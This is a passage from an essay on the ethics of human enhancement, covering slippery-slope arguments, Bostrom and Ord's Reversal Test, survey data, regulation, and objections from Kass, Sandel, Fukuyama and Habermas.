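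Anyone who opposes life extension because it is unnatural or interferes with the body still has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to precedents such as vaccines. These precedents don't weaken the position of someone who accepts vaccines but objects to living for a thousand years.

### People and machine minds

Hughes's second argument doesn't depend on the size of the steps. He imagines a woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People like her would be enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and pay for.

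Hughes thinks Agar's fears apply instead to artificial superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person. Agar warned against creating beings whose interests would diverge from ours and whose power we could not understand, and Hughes believes AI companies are now trying to create such beings. He says superintelligent machines are arriving all at once and that even the people building them don't understand them. He wants democratic states to extend legal status to machine minds only gradually, as the machines earn trust. He calls this a conservative immigration policy and admits the irony, since he favours open immigration for humans.

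The contrast shows that the third premise is weak. Machines have also improved by small steps. Chess programs played like beginners in the 1950s and beat Kasparov in 1997, and no single version made the difference. If a series of small steps made its end point acceptable, Hughes would have to accept superintelligence along with posthumans. He actually values the enhanced woman for her ties to other people. That is a better reason for welcoming her, but it depends on how much she changes. Her prosthesis restores the memory she had lost, and the gene therapy doesn't affect her mind. Agar was worried about people whose minds had grown far beyond everyone else's, and Hughes's example doesn't show that their ties to the rest of us would last.

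### The slippery slope

Bioconservatives cite the same continuity as a warning. *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the bioethics council that Leon Kass led for President George W. Bush, says that powerful medical technologies have "dual uses". A drug that helps sick patients will also attract healthy people who want to look younger, perform better or feel happier.

Such warnings take several forms. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) describes one based on precedent, as when parents let their son go out "just this once" and find that they can no longer refuse. Another relies on vague words, like the puzzle about the heap, and the philosopher Mike McNamee notes that defenders of doping in sport often exploit such vagueness. Used against transhumanism, this second form would start from the premise that a posthuman life is unacceptable, add that each earlier stage differs only slightly from the one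 after it, and conclude that spectacles are unacceptable. Nobody believes that conclusion, but the reasoning is exactly as good as the argument from precedent, so anyone who rejects one should reject the other.

A more serious slippery slope is a prediction about cause and effect. It says that if we allow the early steps, people will in fact go on to the later ones. *Is selecting better than modifying?* examines a version directed against gene editing, according to which editing embryos to prevent severe disease will lead to editing them for height or charisma. It identifies three things the critic has to show:

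- Scientists will be able to do what the critic fears.
- Something will drive people from the first use to the second, such as social pressure or a basic similarity between the two.
- Laws and regulations will fail to stop them.

For embryo selection, the first condition is doubtful, because selecting embryos repeatedly over many generations in the laboratory requires techniques that nobody has. The second has better evidence, since companies already sell parents embryo selection aimed at gaining a few IQ points. The third depends on politics.

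Holm and Takala's *High hopes and automatic escalators* discusses a favourite argument of technology's supporters, the "automatic escalator", and finds it closely related to the predictive slippery slope. It concludes that such arguments often fail. Someone who hopes that hearing aids will lead to superhuman senses is making a forecast, and needs the same evidence for it as someone who fears that outcome.

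### When degree matters

Agar can accept every item on Hughes's list and still reject the end point. He argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* that many objections to enhancement make more sense as objections to its extent. Similarly, warming a bath by one degree makes little difference, but warming it by forty scalds the bather.

Bostrom's comparison with growing up might seem to count against this. Agar, in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, answers that we judge children's choices partly by what they will later know because they will grow up. An adult who doesn't expect radical enhancement has no such future self to consider. If an enhanced judge told her that her love for her husband or for Jane Austen's novels was worthless, she could reasonably ignore him. This is a good defence of people who decline to change, but it doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

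Small steps can also do collective harm even when each one benefits the person who takes it. Sparrow argues in *Enhancement and obsolescence* that if enhancements improved quickly, each new cohort of enhanced young people would soon face better-equipped competitors, and a person might be out of date by her early twenties. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and thinks it could be rational to prohibit some enhancements. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* replies that computers, phones and better schooling also leave people behind, and questions why genes should be treated differently. One difference is that adults can buy a new phone but can't benefit from later improvements in embryo selection.

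Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, tries to keep the transhumanist goal while accepting much of what Agar says about degree. He proposes that a society should adopt one set of moderate enhancements, live with it until it becomes normal, and only then consider another. After enough generations, people would have capacities that look radical to us but only slightly improved to their own parents. To make sure that no individual goes through a radical change, he adds three conditions:

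- Any new enhancement must be moderate compared with what the person could do before.
- That starting point is to be measured at the age of two or later.
- Children must receive some of the accumulated enhancements before birth or in early childhood, before they have values or an identity to lose.

Brennan argues that society should not proceed if scientists could find only a radical next step, though he would make an exception for people who had fallen behind and wanted to catch up. He admits that his plan will disappoint most transhumanists, because none of them would live to become posthuman. They may also object that the plan depends on changing infants, while the right to change one's body, as Sandberg describes it, covers informed, consenting adults.

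Brennan also concedes that the people at the end of the process might have as little fellow feeling for us as we do for *Homo erectus*. He describes this as a loss that progress requires, and one that each generation will have chosen with a fair idea of what comes next. But each generation would choose only its own step, like the man who approves ten treatments one by one, and by the end there might be nobody left who could say what had been worth keeping.

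### The Reversal Test

Perhaps people are reluctant to leave the present human condition only because they are used to it. Danaher, discussing Agar's case for moderate enhancement as the safer bet, admits that radical enhancement might bring new kinds of good, but asks whether it isn't better to stick with what we know. Bostrom and Ord argue in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that preferring the familiar in this way is often a mistake.

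There is evidence that people favour an option merely because they already have it. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. In that group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep theirs, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

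Bostrom and Ord then turn to intelligence. Suppose a safe treatment would make everyone a little cleverer, and someone says the overall consequences would be bad. Their test goes as follows:

1. Ask the critic whether it would be good to make everyone a little less intelligent instead.
2. If she says that would be bad too, she believes that a small move in either direction makes things worse, so our present level must be a local optimum, like the top of a hill.
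3. Most points on a landscape are not hilltops, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we were standing on one.
4. She therefore owes an explanation. If she can't give one, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The critic can sometimes meet the challenge, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways of trying. She might say that evolution has already found the best value. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but they think it is much less plausible for intelligence, since our ancestors never had to read or do algebra, and the extra food and difficult births that came with larger brains matter less now. She might also point to the cost of changing over. If everyone became four inches taller, people would need new clothes, doors and cars for no obvious benefit, so Bostrom and Ord agree that it might be better to leave height alone.

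An opponent of cognitive enhancement might also appeal to risk. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord answer that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or medicine. The opponent might also say that we have no duty to create better people, only to benefit those who exist. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would be foolish to swallow lead paint and become slightly duller, so they have reason to want to be slightly brighter.

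Kass's council came close to applying the test to its own argument. *Beyond Therapy* raised the possibility that, if very long lives are bad, we might already live too long, but said the council would not favour a return to shorter lives. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there. If both shorter and longer lives would be worse, the council needed to explain why the present length is about right.

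### Poison in the water

The Double Reversal Test is meant to address the burdens and risks of changing over. Bostrom and Ord's example has no figures, but in a version with invented ones, average intelligence starts at 100.

1. A chemical gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It causes mild brain damage that would lower the average to 95.
2. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Everyone takes it, and the average stays at 100. Almost anyone would approve.
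3. Years later the chemical begins to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and the average will rise to 105.
4. Should they add more poison to keep the average at 100? That would be absurd.
5. But if it is good to let the average rise to 105 now, it would have been good to use the therapy to raise it from 100 to 105 in the first place, with no chemical in the water.

The status quo can mean either the present level of ability or whatever happens if nobody interferes, and the story separates the two. Taking the therapy preserves the present level of ability, while letting the poison fade means not interfering. The people in the story end up above the old average and have to adjust to it, so the judgement that they should not go back already takes the difficulty of adjusting into account.

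Part of the horror at step 4 may come from the fact that poisoning a water supply is wrong whatever it does to the average. Bostrom and Ord say they are considering only consequences. A fairer question is whether the people in the story should be sorry that their brains heal. It is hard to think of a reason why they should, so the argument still holds.

The two tests show that a preference for the present level of a capacity needs a reason, and that the usual reasons are weak for small increases in intelligence. They don't show that very large increases would be good. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the verdict becomes less definite as the change gets bigger, because a larger change is more likely to go past a point where value peaks. Agar's graph of value has such a peak. It passes the Reversal Test at our present level, where value is still rising, but value falls at higher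 levels.

In another footnote they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and then a recovery. With the invented figures, twenty-six such rounds would raise the average by 130 points, about as much as Shulman and Bostrom projected for ten generations of embryo selection. They ask whether there is any point at which people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

The argument from repeated small improvements is stronger than a heap argument because it doesn't rely on vagueness. If each stage really is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. But it is hard to know that every stage is better. People today can judge the first round of enhancement because they know what it is like to be a little sharper or duller. By the twentieth round, the judges would be people whose minds we can't imagine, and we can only guess how they would judge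 it.

### What people say they would accept

None of this reasoning shows whether people who accept assistance go on to want enhancement. Surveys suggest that most people see a difference between the two. In 2018 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans about changing an unborn baby's genes. Of those asked, 72 per cent thought this appropriate to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60 per cent to lower the risk of serious disease later in life, and only 19 per cent to make the baby more intelligent.

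Pew found a similar gap for brain implants in a survey of 10,260 American adults in November 2021. About 77 per cent favoured implants that would let paralysed people move more, and 64 per cent favoured using them against mental decline in old age. But 56 per cent thought widespread use of implants to process information faster would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good.

These answers suggest that people can accept the first step without feeling committed to the last. But the respondents were considering hypothetical devices, and opinions can shift once a technology is familiar. Researchers would have to question the same people over many years to find out whether this happens.

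A Romanian study, *How disability and assistive technologies knowledge might shape transhumanist orientations* (Cobzeanu, Cobzeanu and colleagues, 2026), looked for a more direct link in an online survey of 863 adults without disabilities in early 2025. Participants rated their knowledge of disability and of assistive technology from 1 to 5, and said how far they agreed with five statements about enhancement, such as that people should use nanotechnology to enhance human abilities.

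People who said they knew more about assistive technology were slightly more favourable to transhumanism. People who knew more about disability were too, but only because they also tended to know more about the technology. The researchers suggest that assistive technology may act as a "conceptual bridge" to ideas about enhancement.

If knowing about assistive technology makes people more favourable to transhumanism, the effect appears small. In a study of Romanians, knowledge of disability, knowledge of assistive technology and age together explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in attitudes to transhumanism. Participants were 23 years old on average and were recruited through social media and professional networks, so they don't represent Romanians in general. Because the study collected data at only one time, it can't show whether learning about hearing aids makes people keener on enhancement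 or people who are keen on technology learn about both, a limitation noted in the paper. It also left out disabled people, so it can't show whether those who use assistive technology want to go beyond it.

People's behaviour is more mixed than their stated views. Healthy students take modafinil and Ritalin, which doctors prescribe for illness, and people who are only slightly overweight take drugs developed for diabetes. BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics Issues Raised by Human Enhancement* points out that medicine has never been limited to repair, citing in-vitro fertilisation as an example. Moving from treatment to moderate enhancement is therefore common. It has not extended to radical enhancement, but this proves little, since nobody has had the chance to go that far. Healthy people have not yet begun using implants this way, because current ones offer them little benefit.

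### How regulators draw the line

Governments have to decide which uses to allow, even if philosophers can't agree on when small improvements add up to fundamental change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes singling out "enhancement technologies" for special control as unlikely to work, since the same device can be used for assistance or enhancement. Regulators mostly look at the purpose for which a company sells a product.

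The US Food and Drug Administration mostly does not regulate low-risk general wellness products, such as relaxation apps. Its 2019 guidance did not treat electrical brain stimulators sold to improve memory as low-risk. But once a drug is approved for a disease, doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, so healthy people can get modafinil legally if a doctor agrees.

The European Union applies its medical device rules to some non-medical products, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull with electric currents or magnetic fields. In 2022 the European Commission put the non-medical versions of this equipment in the highest risk class. This makes sense if the benefit has to justify the danger, because a healthy user has no illness whose treatment could justify the risk of injury.

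UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use on children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor staff productivity. Both warnings concern people who would find it hard to refuse, regardless of what the device can do.

Critics of enhancement might want a firmer line between it and therapy. CBHD's *On Human Bioenhancements*, which opposes enhancement, argues that a line can exist without being sharp. That is true, and tax and traffic laws draw workable lines through gradual differences. But Tabachnick, in *The Blurred Line Between Therapy and Enhancement*, warns that there is no settled standard of normal health and no agreement on what disability means. A ban on everything beyond therapy could therefore prohibit devices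 that disabled people rely on.

A rule based on purpose avoids that danger, but it puts almost no limit on the size of an improvement. A speech implant that let a paralysed woman talk faster than anyone alive would still have a medical purpose. Under most of these rules, regulators would ask whether the implant was safe and whether it worked, but would have no particular reason to ask how far it took her beyond ordinary speech.

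## Objections from human nature, giftedness and dignity

Bioconservatives think an enhancement may be wrong even if it is safe, effective, inexpensive and used only by adults who want it, though they disagree about why. Leon Kass appeals to disgust and to the link between achievement and effort, Michael Sandel to gratitude for what people did not earn, Francis Fukuyama to the basis of human rights, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to a person's authorship of her own life.

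Assistive technology is a useful check on all four objections. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to give a blind woman a screen reader, so an objection to enhancement that also applied to screen readers would be too broad. If a writer exempts screen readers, the exemption should follow from the argument.

### Repugnance

Kass wrote his best-known essay in 1997, soon after the announcement of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. He was attacking human cloning, but his reasoning could apply to any biotechnology that disgusts people. In the expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he asks whether anyone can fully explain what is wrong with incest between a father and daughter, even when she consents, or with mutilating a corpse. Someone who objected to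 incest only because inbreeding causes genetic disease would seem to have overlooked the main reason it is wrong.

Kass concludes that revulsion may be sound even when we can't fully justify it, and that in crucial cases it expresses "deep wisdom". He treats widespread revulsion as evidence that something is being violated, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls it timidity or superstition.

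Critics object, however, that disgust has also supported racism and anti-Semitism, as Darwinian Conservatism's *The Yuck Factor and the Evolution of Moral Disgust* (2009) reports. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. Many of the others felt revulsion, and under Kass's rule the couples would have had to prove that it was mere superstition. Kass could answer that this repugnance was not one of the wise ones, but he would then need something other than the feeling itself to tell which are wise.

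In practice Kass gives reasons. A friend asked him to suppose that human beings naturally reproduced without sex and an inventor proposed introducing it. Would he have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? Kass replied that there could be no human life without sexual reproduction. He argued that only sexual animals look for others of their kind in pursuit of something beyond their own survival, and that human love grew out of that search. Whether or not this is a good argument against cloning, a reader can assess it without feeling repugnance.

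Disgust is an even worse guide to the border between assistance and enhancement. From 1881 to 1974 a Chicago by-law kept people off the streets if disease or deformity made them an "unsightly or disgusting object", and some people still recoil from a facial prosthesis or a colostomy bag. Yet some of the boldest transhumanist proposals, such as living in good health to 150, disgust hardly anyone. Kass objects to such long lives on other grounds, to do with mortality.

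### The doer and the deed

The argument from effort is more careful. The bioethics council that Kass led developed it in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), mainly with examples from sport. The council first considers the usual objections to drugs in sport and finds none of them sufficient. If the rules allowed steroids, users would have no unfair advantage. Athletes would feel pressure to take them, but rivals who train harder also put pressure on one another. Steroids are dangerous, but so are boxing and hockey.

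The council then looks at how runners have improved. The ancient Greeks ran barefoot. Later runners gained shoes, cleats, better food, weight training and coaching, then injections that raise the number of red blood cells, and one day perhaps genes for stronger muscles. The use of equipment can't be the point at which improvement becomes troubling, because the equipment a sport allows is often a matter of convention. Tennis allows graphite rackets, for example, while baseball forbids bats with cork inside.

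The council objects to the way drugs change the athlete's body. In training, a runner improves a capacity by using it, and she can see how the work leads to the result. A drug improves the capacity in a way unrelated to using it, and she can only wait to feel the effect. The council admits that taking a drug is a choice, but calls it "a calculating act of will to bypass one's own will". The drugged athlete does run, unlike a man who goes round the track faster on roller skates, but the council thinks her performance is less fully her own and loses some of its dignity as a human act.

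This account of training is too simple. The council itself says that steroids work partly by letting athletes train more, so a weightlifter who takes them may put in more effort than one who doesn't. Athletes are also allowed to sleep in tents filled with low-oxygen air, which prompts the body to make extra red blood cells much as the banned injections do. An athlete sleeping in a tent is as passive as one getting an injection, and probably understands the process no better.

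The council also accepts some drugs that assist performance. It sees no cheating when a surgeon takes something to steady her hand or a pianist takes something to keep his palms dry, because the drug isn't the source of the skill. It grants that a student who stays alert on Ritalin is still the one doing the learning. But it doubts that someone who downloaded a physics textbook into a chip in her brain would thereby know any physics. That doubt is reasonable, but no such chip exists, and the doubt doesn't apply to most existing enhancements.

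In his essay on posthuman dignity, Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of the word. Dignity can be a moral status that entitles everyone to basic respect, or an excellence, a worthy or noble quality that some people have more of than others. The council's complaint about the drugged runner concerns excellence, since nobody suggests that she loses her rights. Bostrom argues that technology need not reduce dignity of this kind. To a hunter-gatherer, people who read, fly and live in cities of millions might already look posthuman, yet these changes have not degraded us.

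Effort also matters much less outside contests and examinations. A woman who reaches 110 in good health because of a drug has not falsely claimed an achievement, so the argument barely applies to extending healthspan.

The contrast between active and passive improvement handles most assistive devices well. Marcel Hug, a Swiss wheelchair racer, has finished a marathon in under 78 minutes, about forty minutes faster than the best runners. Wheelchair racing is a different activity from running, not an imitation of it, and has its own training and champions. A screen reader reads the words aloud, but the listener still has to understand them. Electrodes that calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease are harder to accommodate, because they act directly on a passive brain by means the patient can't follow. The council doesn't object to artificial means in healing, but then it is judging the treatment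 by its purpose rather than by whether the improvement is active or passive. It therefore still has to distinguish treatment from enhancement, as in the case of the two short boys who fall on either side of that line.

### Life as a gift

Sandel sat on Kass's council but thinks effort is the wrong thing to defend. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) compares two baseball players, Pete Rose, who had modest gifts and succeeded through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who played with effortless grace. Sandel asks which would disappoint us more if both turned out to have taken drugs. He thinks sport is about excellence, which consists partly in displaying talents the athlete did nothing to deserve. He argues that no one believes a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan should have a bigger contract. On this view the drugged athlete is engaged in "a kind of high-tech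 striving" rather than avoiding effort, and wants to control even the part of his ability that came to him by luck.

Sandel arrives at this diagnosis by setting aside other objections one at a time. His clearest example is choosing a child's sex. People who believe an embryo is a person object to discarding embryos, but a clinic in Virginia offered to sort sperm before conception, so there were no embryos to discard. Others fear a shortage of girls, but the clinic accepted only couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of. Any unease that remains must concern the wish itself. He calls this wish hyperagency, a "Promethean aspiration to remake nature", and contrasts it with a sense that life is a gift.

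Sandel thinks parents have the most to lose here. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we take our children as they come, which teaches what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". May also distinguishes accepting love, which affirms the child as she is, from transforming love, which seeks her good. Parents need both, so Sandel doesn't object to piano lessons, but he thinks many ambitious parents already overdo transforming love.

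Defenders of enhancement argue from precedent that choosing a child's genes is no different from paying for tutors and tennis camps. Sandel largely agrees, but he sees the similarity as a reason to worry about tutors and camps too.

Sandel expects that if people stop seeing talents as gifts, they will lose humility, because parents would no longer have to live with what they did not choose. They would also carry more responsibility, because others could blame them for whatever they could have chosen. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a review of the book that grew out of Sandel's essay, gives the example of Down syndrome. Where prenatal testing and abortion are available, having a child with the condition is usually a matter of choice, even if the only choice was to refuse the test.

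The reviewer thinks the greatest of Sandel's worries is the third, about solidarity. Successful people who regard their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with those who were less lucky. Sandel compares this to insurance. Because no one knows who will fall ill, people who will stay healthy pay into the same pool as those who won't. With perfect genetic knowledge, the healthy might leave.

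The solidarity argument applies poorly to designed children, though they are Sandel's main subject. A pianist whose parents chose her genes did nothing to deserve her talent. She owes it to her parents and a clinic instead of to chance, and has as much reason as DiMaggio to feel lucky. The people who might come to think of themselves as self-made are adults who enhance themselves. Even for them, the loss of solidarity is a prediction, and whether it happens depends largely on institutions. For example, a national health service that everyone funds through taxes doesn't lose its healthy members when they learn their genetic risks.

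A more basic problem is that many of nature's gifts are terrible. Bostrom lists cancer, malaria, dementia and starvation among those we are wise to refuse. Kass's council made the same point about its colleague's idea. It valued the respectful attitude as a restraint, but said we could not use it to decide which gifts to accept and which to fight. To decide that, the council thought, we would have to find something good in human nature beyond the fact that it was given to us.

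The philosopher Frances Kamm, in *Is There a Problem With Enhancement?* (2005), adds that people who enhance themselves or their children usually want some particular good, such as health or a better memory, and may not care about mastery. She also argues that an act may be permissible even when the motive is bad. Allen Buchanan similarly argues in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that people can want to improve one thing without wanting to control everything, and that plenty would remain outside anyone's control. Parents who gained six IQ points by choosing among ten embryos would still not know whether their child would be funny or kind, or would ever want to do mathematics.

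Sandel says that healing is compatible with seeing life as a gift, because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. A hearing aid fits this description, but a screen reader fits it less well, since its user's eyes work no better than before. Sandel's emphasis on attitude gives a better reason to exempt the screen reader from his objection, because an office worker who wants to read her email isn't trying to remake nature. But a man who wants to be well enough at 110 to see his great-grandchildren may be just as modest, in which case the objection may not apply to him either.

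Sandel's exemption for illness also doesn't settle whether his objection applies to cochlear implants for deaf babies. The implant is healing if deafness is an illness. But many Deaf people believe deafness is a normal variation among children, and on that view hearing parents who choose the implant are refusing the unbidden.

### A gift with a giver

Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, notes that Sandel insists life can be a gift without anyone having given it. People speak of a musician's gifts without meaning that they came from God. Religious believers, however, think the gift has a giver, whose purposes might show what people may change.

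The latest papal teaching in this area is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of church teaching. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Vatican press bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The pope signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers in the age of the factory. Leo XIV had already said that he took his name partly because he sees AI as another industrial revolution.

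Catholic writers soon applied the letter to the human body. In *The Enhanced Games are like the Olympics with steroids*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Byrnes (2026) discussed the drug-assisted contest held in Las Vegas that same month. Its founder has said that he is "on a mission to build a new superhumanity", which Byrnes says is precisely what the encyclical warns against. Steroids and artificial intelligence have little in common as technologies, but the objection here, as in Sandel, is to the ambition behind them.

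*Dignitas Personae*, which the Vatican's doctrinal office issued in 2008, accepts in principle gene therapy that treats disease in a patient's non-reproductive cells, but rejects genetic engineering meant to improve the human gene pool. Among other objections, it argues that such a programme would stigmatise people who lacked the favoured qualities, and that anyone trying to create a new type of human being is trying to take the Creator's place.

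A believer who thinks God wills people to be whole can explain why malaria is not a gift to treasure, which Sandel can't easily do. On this view, doctors who restore health are helping to carry out God's will. The same reasoning supports wheelchairs and hearing aids, which serve a person without trying to replace her with something else.

The argument persuades only people who believe in a giver, and not all of them, because believers can disagree about what the giver wants. Inventiveness is presumably a gift as well, and Kass's council counted our power to alter the world among the things we did not make. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, think that God intends people to use that power on themselves.

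### Factor X

Fukuyama, another member of the council, starts from politics. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he asks what entitles human beings to equal rights when they differ so much in strength, intelligence and character. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has the same basic rights, whatever their abilities.
2. These rights must therefore rest on something that remains when we strip away the differences. Fukuyama calls it Factor X.
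3. Factor X can't be reason, language, emotion or consciousness alone. It is all of these together, in a whole that people develop because of their human genetic endowment.
4. Changing that endowment could therefore destroy what everyone's rights rest on.

Francis Fukuyama thinks tampering with any part of human nature is dangerous because nobody knows how the parts fit together. In a 2004 article for *Foreign Policy*, he named transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea and argued that our good traits depend on our bad ones. He wrote that people who were never violent could not defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love.

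Buchanan's *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009) challenges the assumption that human nature deserves protection as a whole. If human nature means the traits that most people share because of how the species evolved, it includes cruelty and hatred of outsiders along with sympathy and love. A trait is therefore not good just because it belongs to human nature, and whether changing human nature is bad depends on which part changes. Fukuyama could accept that some traits are bad but insist that they can't be removed without affecting the good ones. Buchanan thinks this biological claim is far too sweeping. Organisms have considerable redundancy and many fairly independent parts, or else a single mutation would usually severely damage them. Some people are also much less jealous than others without seeming to love their families any less.

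Bostrom's distinction is most useful against the last step. Factor X is supposed to support dignity as moral status, and Bostrom sees no reason why posthumans should lack that status or why humans should lose it when posthumans appear. Western societies once reserved full moral status for men of property, then extended it to other men, to women and to people of every race, and those who already had it kept it. Bostrom thinks it could be extended to posthumans in the same way.

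Fukuyama might say that all these extensions took place within one species, but species membership is a strange basis for rights. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) introduces the philosopher Joseph Vukov's alternative. For Vukov, an individual is a person if it belongs to a natural kind whose members normally have some advanced mental capacity. A natural kind here is one with standards of normal functioning, as dogs have and circles don't. By this definition an intelligent alien is a person, and so is a baby or someone with severe brain damage, because human beings can normally reason.

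Vukov's proposal protects people whose abilities fall short, the group Fukuyama was most concerned about, and it allows for posthumans. But it is awkward for transhumanists, because Vukov also holds that a member of a natural kind can't stop belonging to that kind and continue to exist. If humanity is a natural kind, no one could survive ceasing to be human. A person who acquired posthuman capacities would either still be human or no longer exist.

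Porter adds that the protection might not be mutual. Posthumans whose minds were as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a beetle's might not regard anything we do as advanced. This is a serious fear, but it concerns how powerful beings would treat weaker ones, and we would have reason to be afraid even if we shared an essence with posthumans.

Fukuyama's argument doesn't apply to assistive technology, because spectacles and wheelchairs leave the genetic endowment as it was. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to much of the transhumanist programme. A brain implant wouldn't change a healthy person's genes. Parents who choose among ten embryos choose among ordinary human endowments, any of which they might have passed on by chance. Factor X becomes relevant only when scientists write something new into the genome, or repeat selection for so many generations that the result falls outside the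 human range.

### The author of a life

Habermas is also concerned with genes, but asks who chose them. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) he argues that people can regard themselves as free and equal only if each can see herself as the sole author of her own life. Someone who learned that her parents had chosen her genes might not be able to see herself that way.

Habermas distinguishes choosing a child's genes from shaping her through upbringing. A girl whose parents pushed her towards the violin can argue with them, and when she grows up she can reject what they wanted or make it her own. If they chose a gene for her before birth, he argues, their intention is fixed in her body without any conversation in which she could say no. The relationship also runs only one way, since she can never design them in return. He thinks choosing her genes blurs the difference between what has grown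 and what someone has made.

He makes an exception for genetic intervention against an extreme evil, such as a terrible disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree to it, which they can't do for a trait such as musical ability.

Bostrom replies that a designed child would have as much choice about her life as someone whose genes came by chance, and more if the changes gave her better health or a wider range of talents. Sandel, who opposes enhancement, agrees that children who are not designed don't choose their own traits either, but are "at the mercy of the genetic lottery".

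Neither reply quite meets the objection. Someone tripped by a neighbour has a grievance that someone who trips over a root does not, even if both fall equally hard. Habermas is worried about the presence of another person's intention, and giving the girl more options doesn't remove it. His argument is persuasive where the intention is specific, as when parents want a concert violinist and she knows it. It is much weaker where they wanted something useful in almost any life, such as a strong immune system, because it is hard to see how she would be carrying out anyone's plan by staying healthy.

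Being the "sole author" of one's life is also a very high standard. Children don't choose their first language or early religion, and no later argument can change their mother tongue. Parents who only select an embryo don't change its genes. Habermas objects to testing embryos too, because it means creating a life on approval. But that objection, which is close to Sandel's, concerns how parents regard embryos rather than a designer's influence on the child's life.

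The greatest limitation of Habermas's argument is that it doesn't apply to adults who change themselves. A woman of forty who takes a drug to extend her healthspan has chosen the change herself. Sandel makes this point against autonomy objections in general, which can't explain unease about people who enhance themselves. Most of the changes Bostrom and More recommend are ones adults would make to themselves, as are all those that Sandberg's morphological freedom protects. Brennan's gradual programme is more open to the objection, because it enhances children before they have values of their own, when Habermas thinks nobody has the right to decide for them.

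Among assistive devices, only those that parents choose for small children raise Habermas's question. Spectacles and hearing aids are easy to justify, since a child can take them off. A cochlear implant requires surgery on a baby, and the presumption that she would agree to it is weaker than it looks to hearing parents, since the National Association of the Deaf objected to implants in children in 1991. But she can switch the implant off when she is older, and so reject her parents' choice, much as a child made to learn the violin can give it up. A child whose genes were designed by her parents can't reject their choice in this way.

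### Where Agar parts company

Agar opposes radical enhancement without relying on any of these arguments. *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), which he wrote before *Humanity's End*, defends parents' freedom to choose some of their children's genes. He doesn't trust disgust to detect wrongdoing, and he doesn't think a trait deserves respect because it is natural. Of the four, Fukuyama is closest to him, since both think being human matters. But Fukuyama thinks everyone's rights come from being human, while Agar thinks being human gives a particular person reasons to enjoy and care about certain things.

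The table applies each objection to the same cases. It covers only the arguments described here, so it omits Kass's separate argument against long life.

| Does the objection apply to... | Council: effort | Sandel: gift | Fukuyama: Factor X | Habermas: authorship | Agar: degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a screen reader for a blind adult? | No | No | No | No | No |
| a drug that gives an adult an elite athlete's strength? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
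| choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| a drug that gives an adult a healthspan of 150 years? | No | Probably | Unclear | No | Yes |

Agar can accept a treatment that Sandel would refuse, because a gain of six IQ points is small and Agar's objection does not depend on the parents' motives. Agar also objects to de Grey's periodic repairs, which Sandel would find harder to reject. Each repair would look like medicine, and Sandel says that medicine which restores the body honours nature. A man who went back for every repair might live for several centuries while asking only to be healed, and Sandel would have trouble saying at which visit he began to seek mastery. Agar wouldn't need to, because he objects to the cumulative result of the repairs, whatever the man's motives.

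## Equality between enhanced and unenhanced people

People who stay unenhanced may also have reason to object to enhancement. If enhancements were expensive, the rich would buy them and use the advantage to get richer. And if some people came to have minds far beyond everyone else's, it might be right to put their interests first, as we now put human interests before those of sheep. Money could in principle solve the problem of cost, but fair access would not help people who stayed unenhanced and whose interests now counted for less.

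### Wide access and haste

Bostrom makes wide access one of the basic conditions of the transhumanist project. Ideally, he says, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman. His moral reasons are that wide access would be fairer, reduce inequality, express solidarity and relieve more suffering. He appeals to self-interest too, since people who support wide access improve their own chances of becoming posthuman and those of the people they love. Wide access would also win the project more supporters, and people might explore a wider range of posthuman lives.

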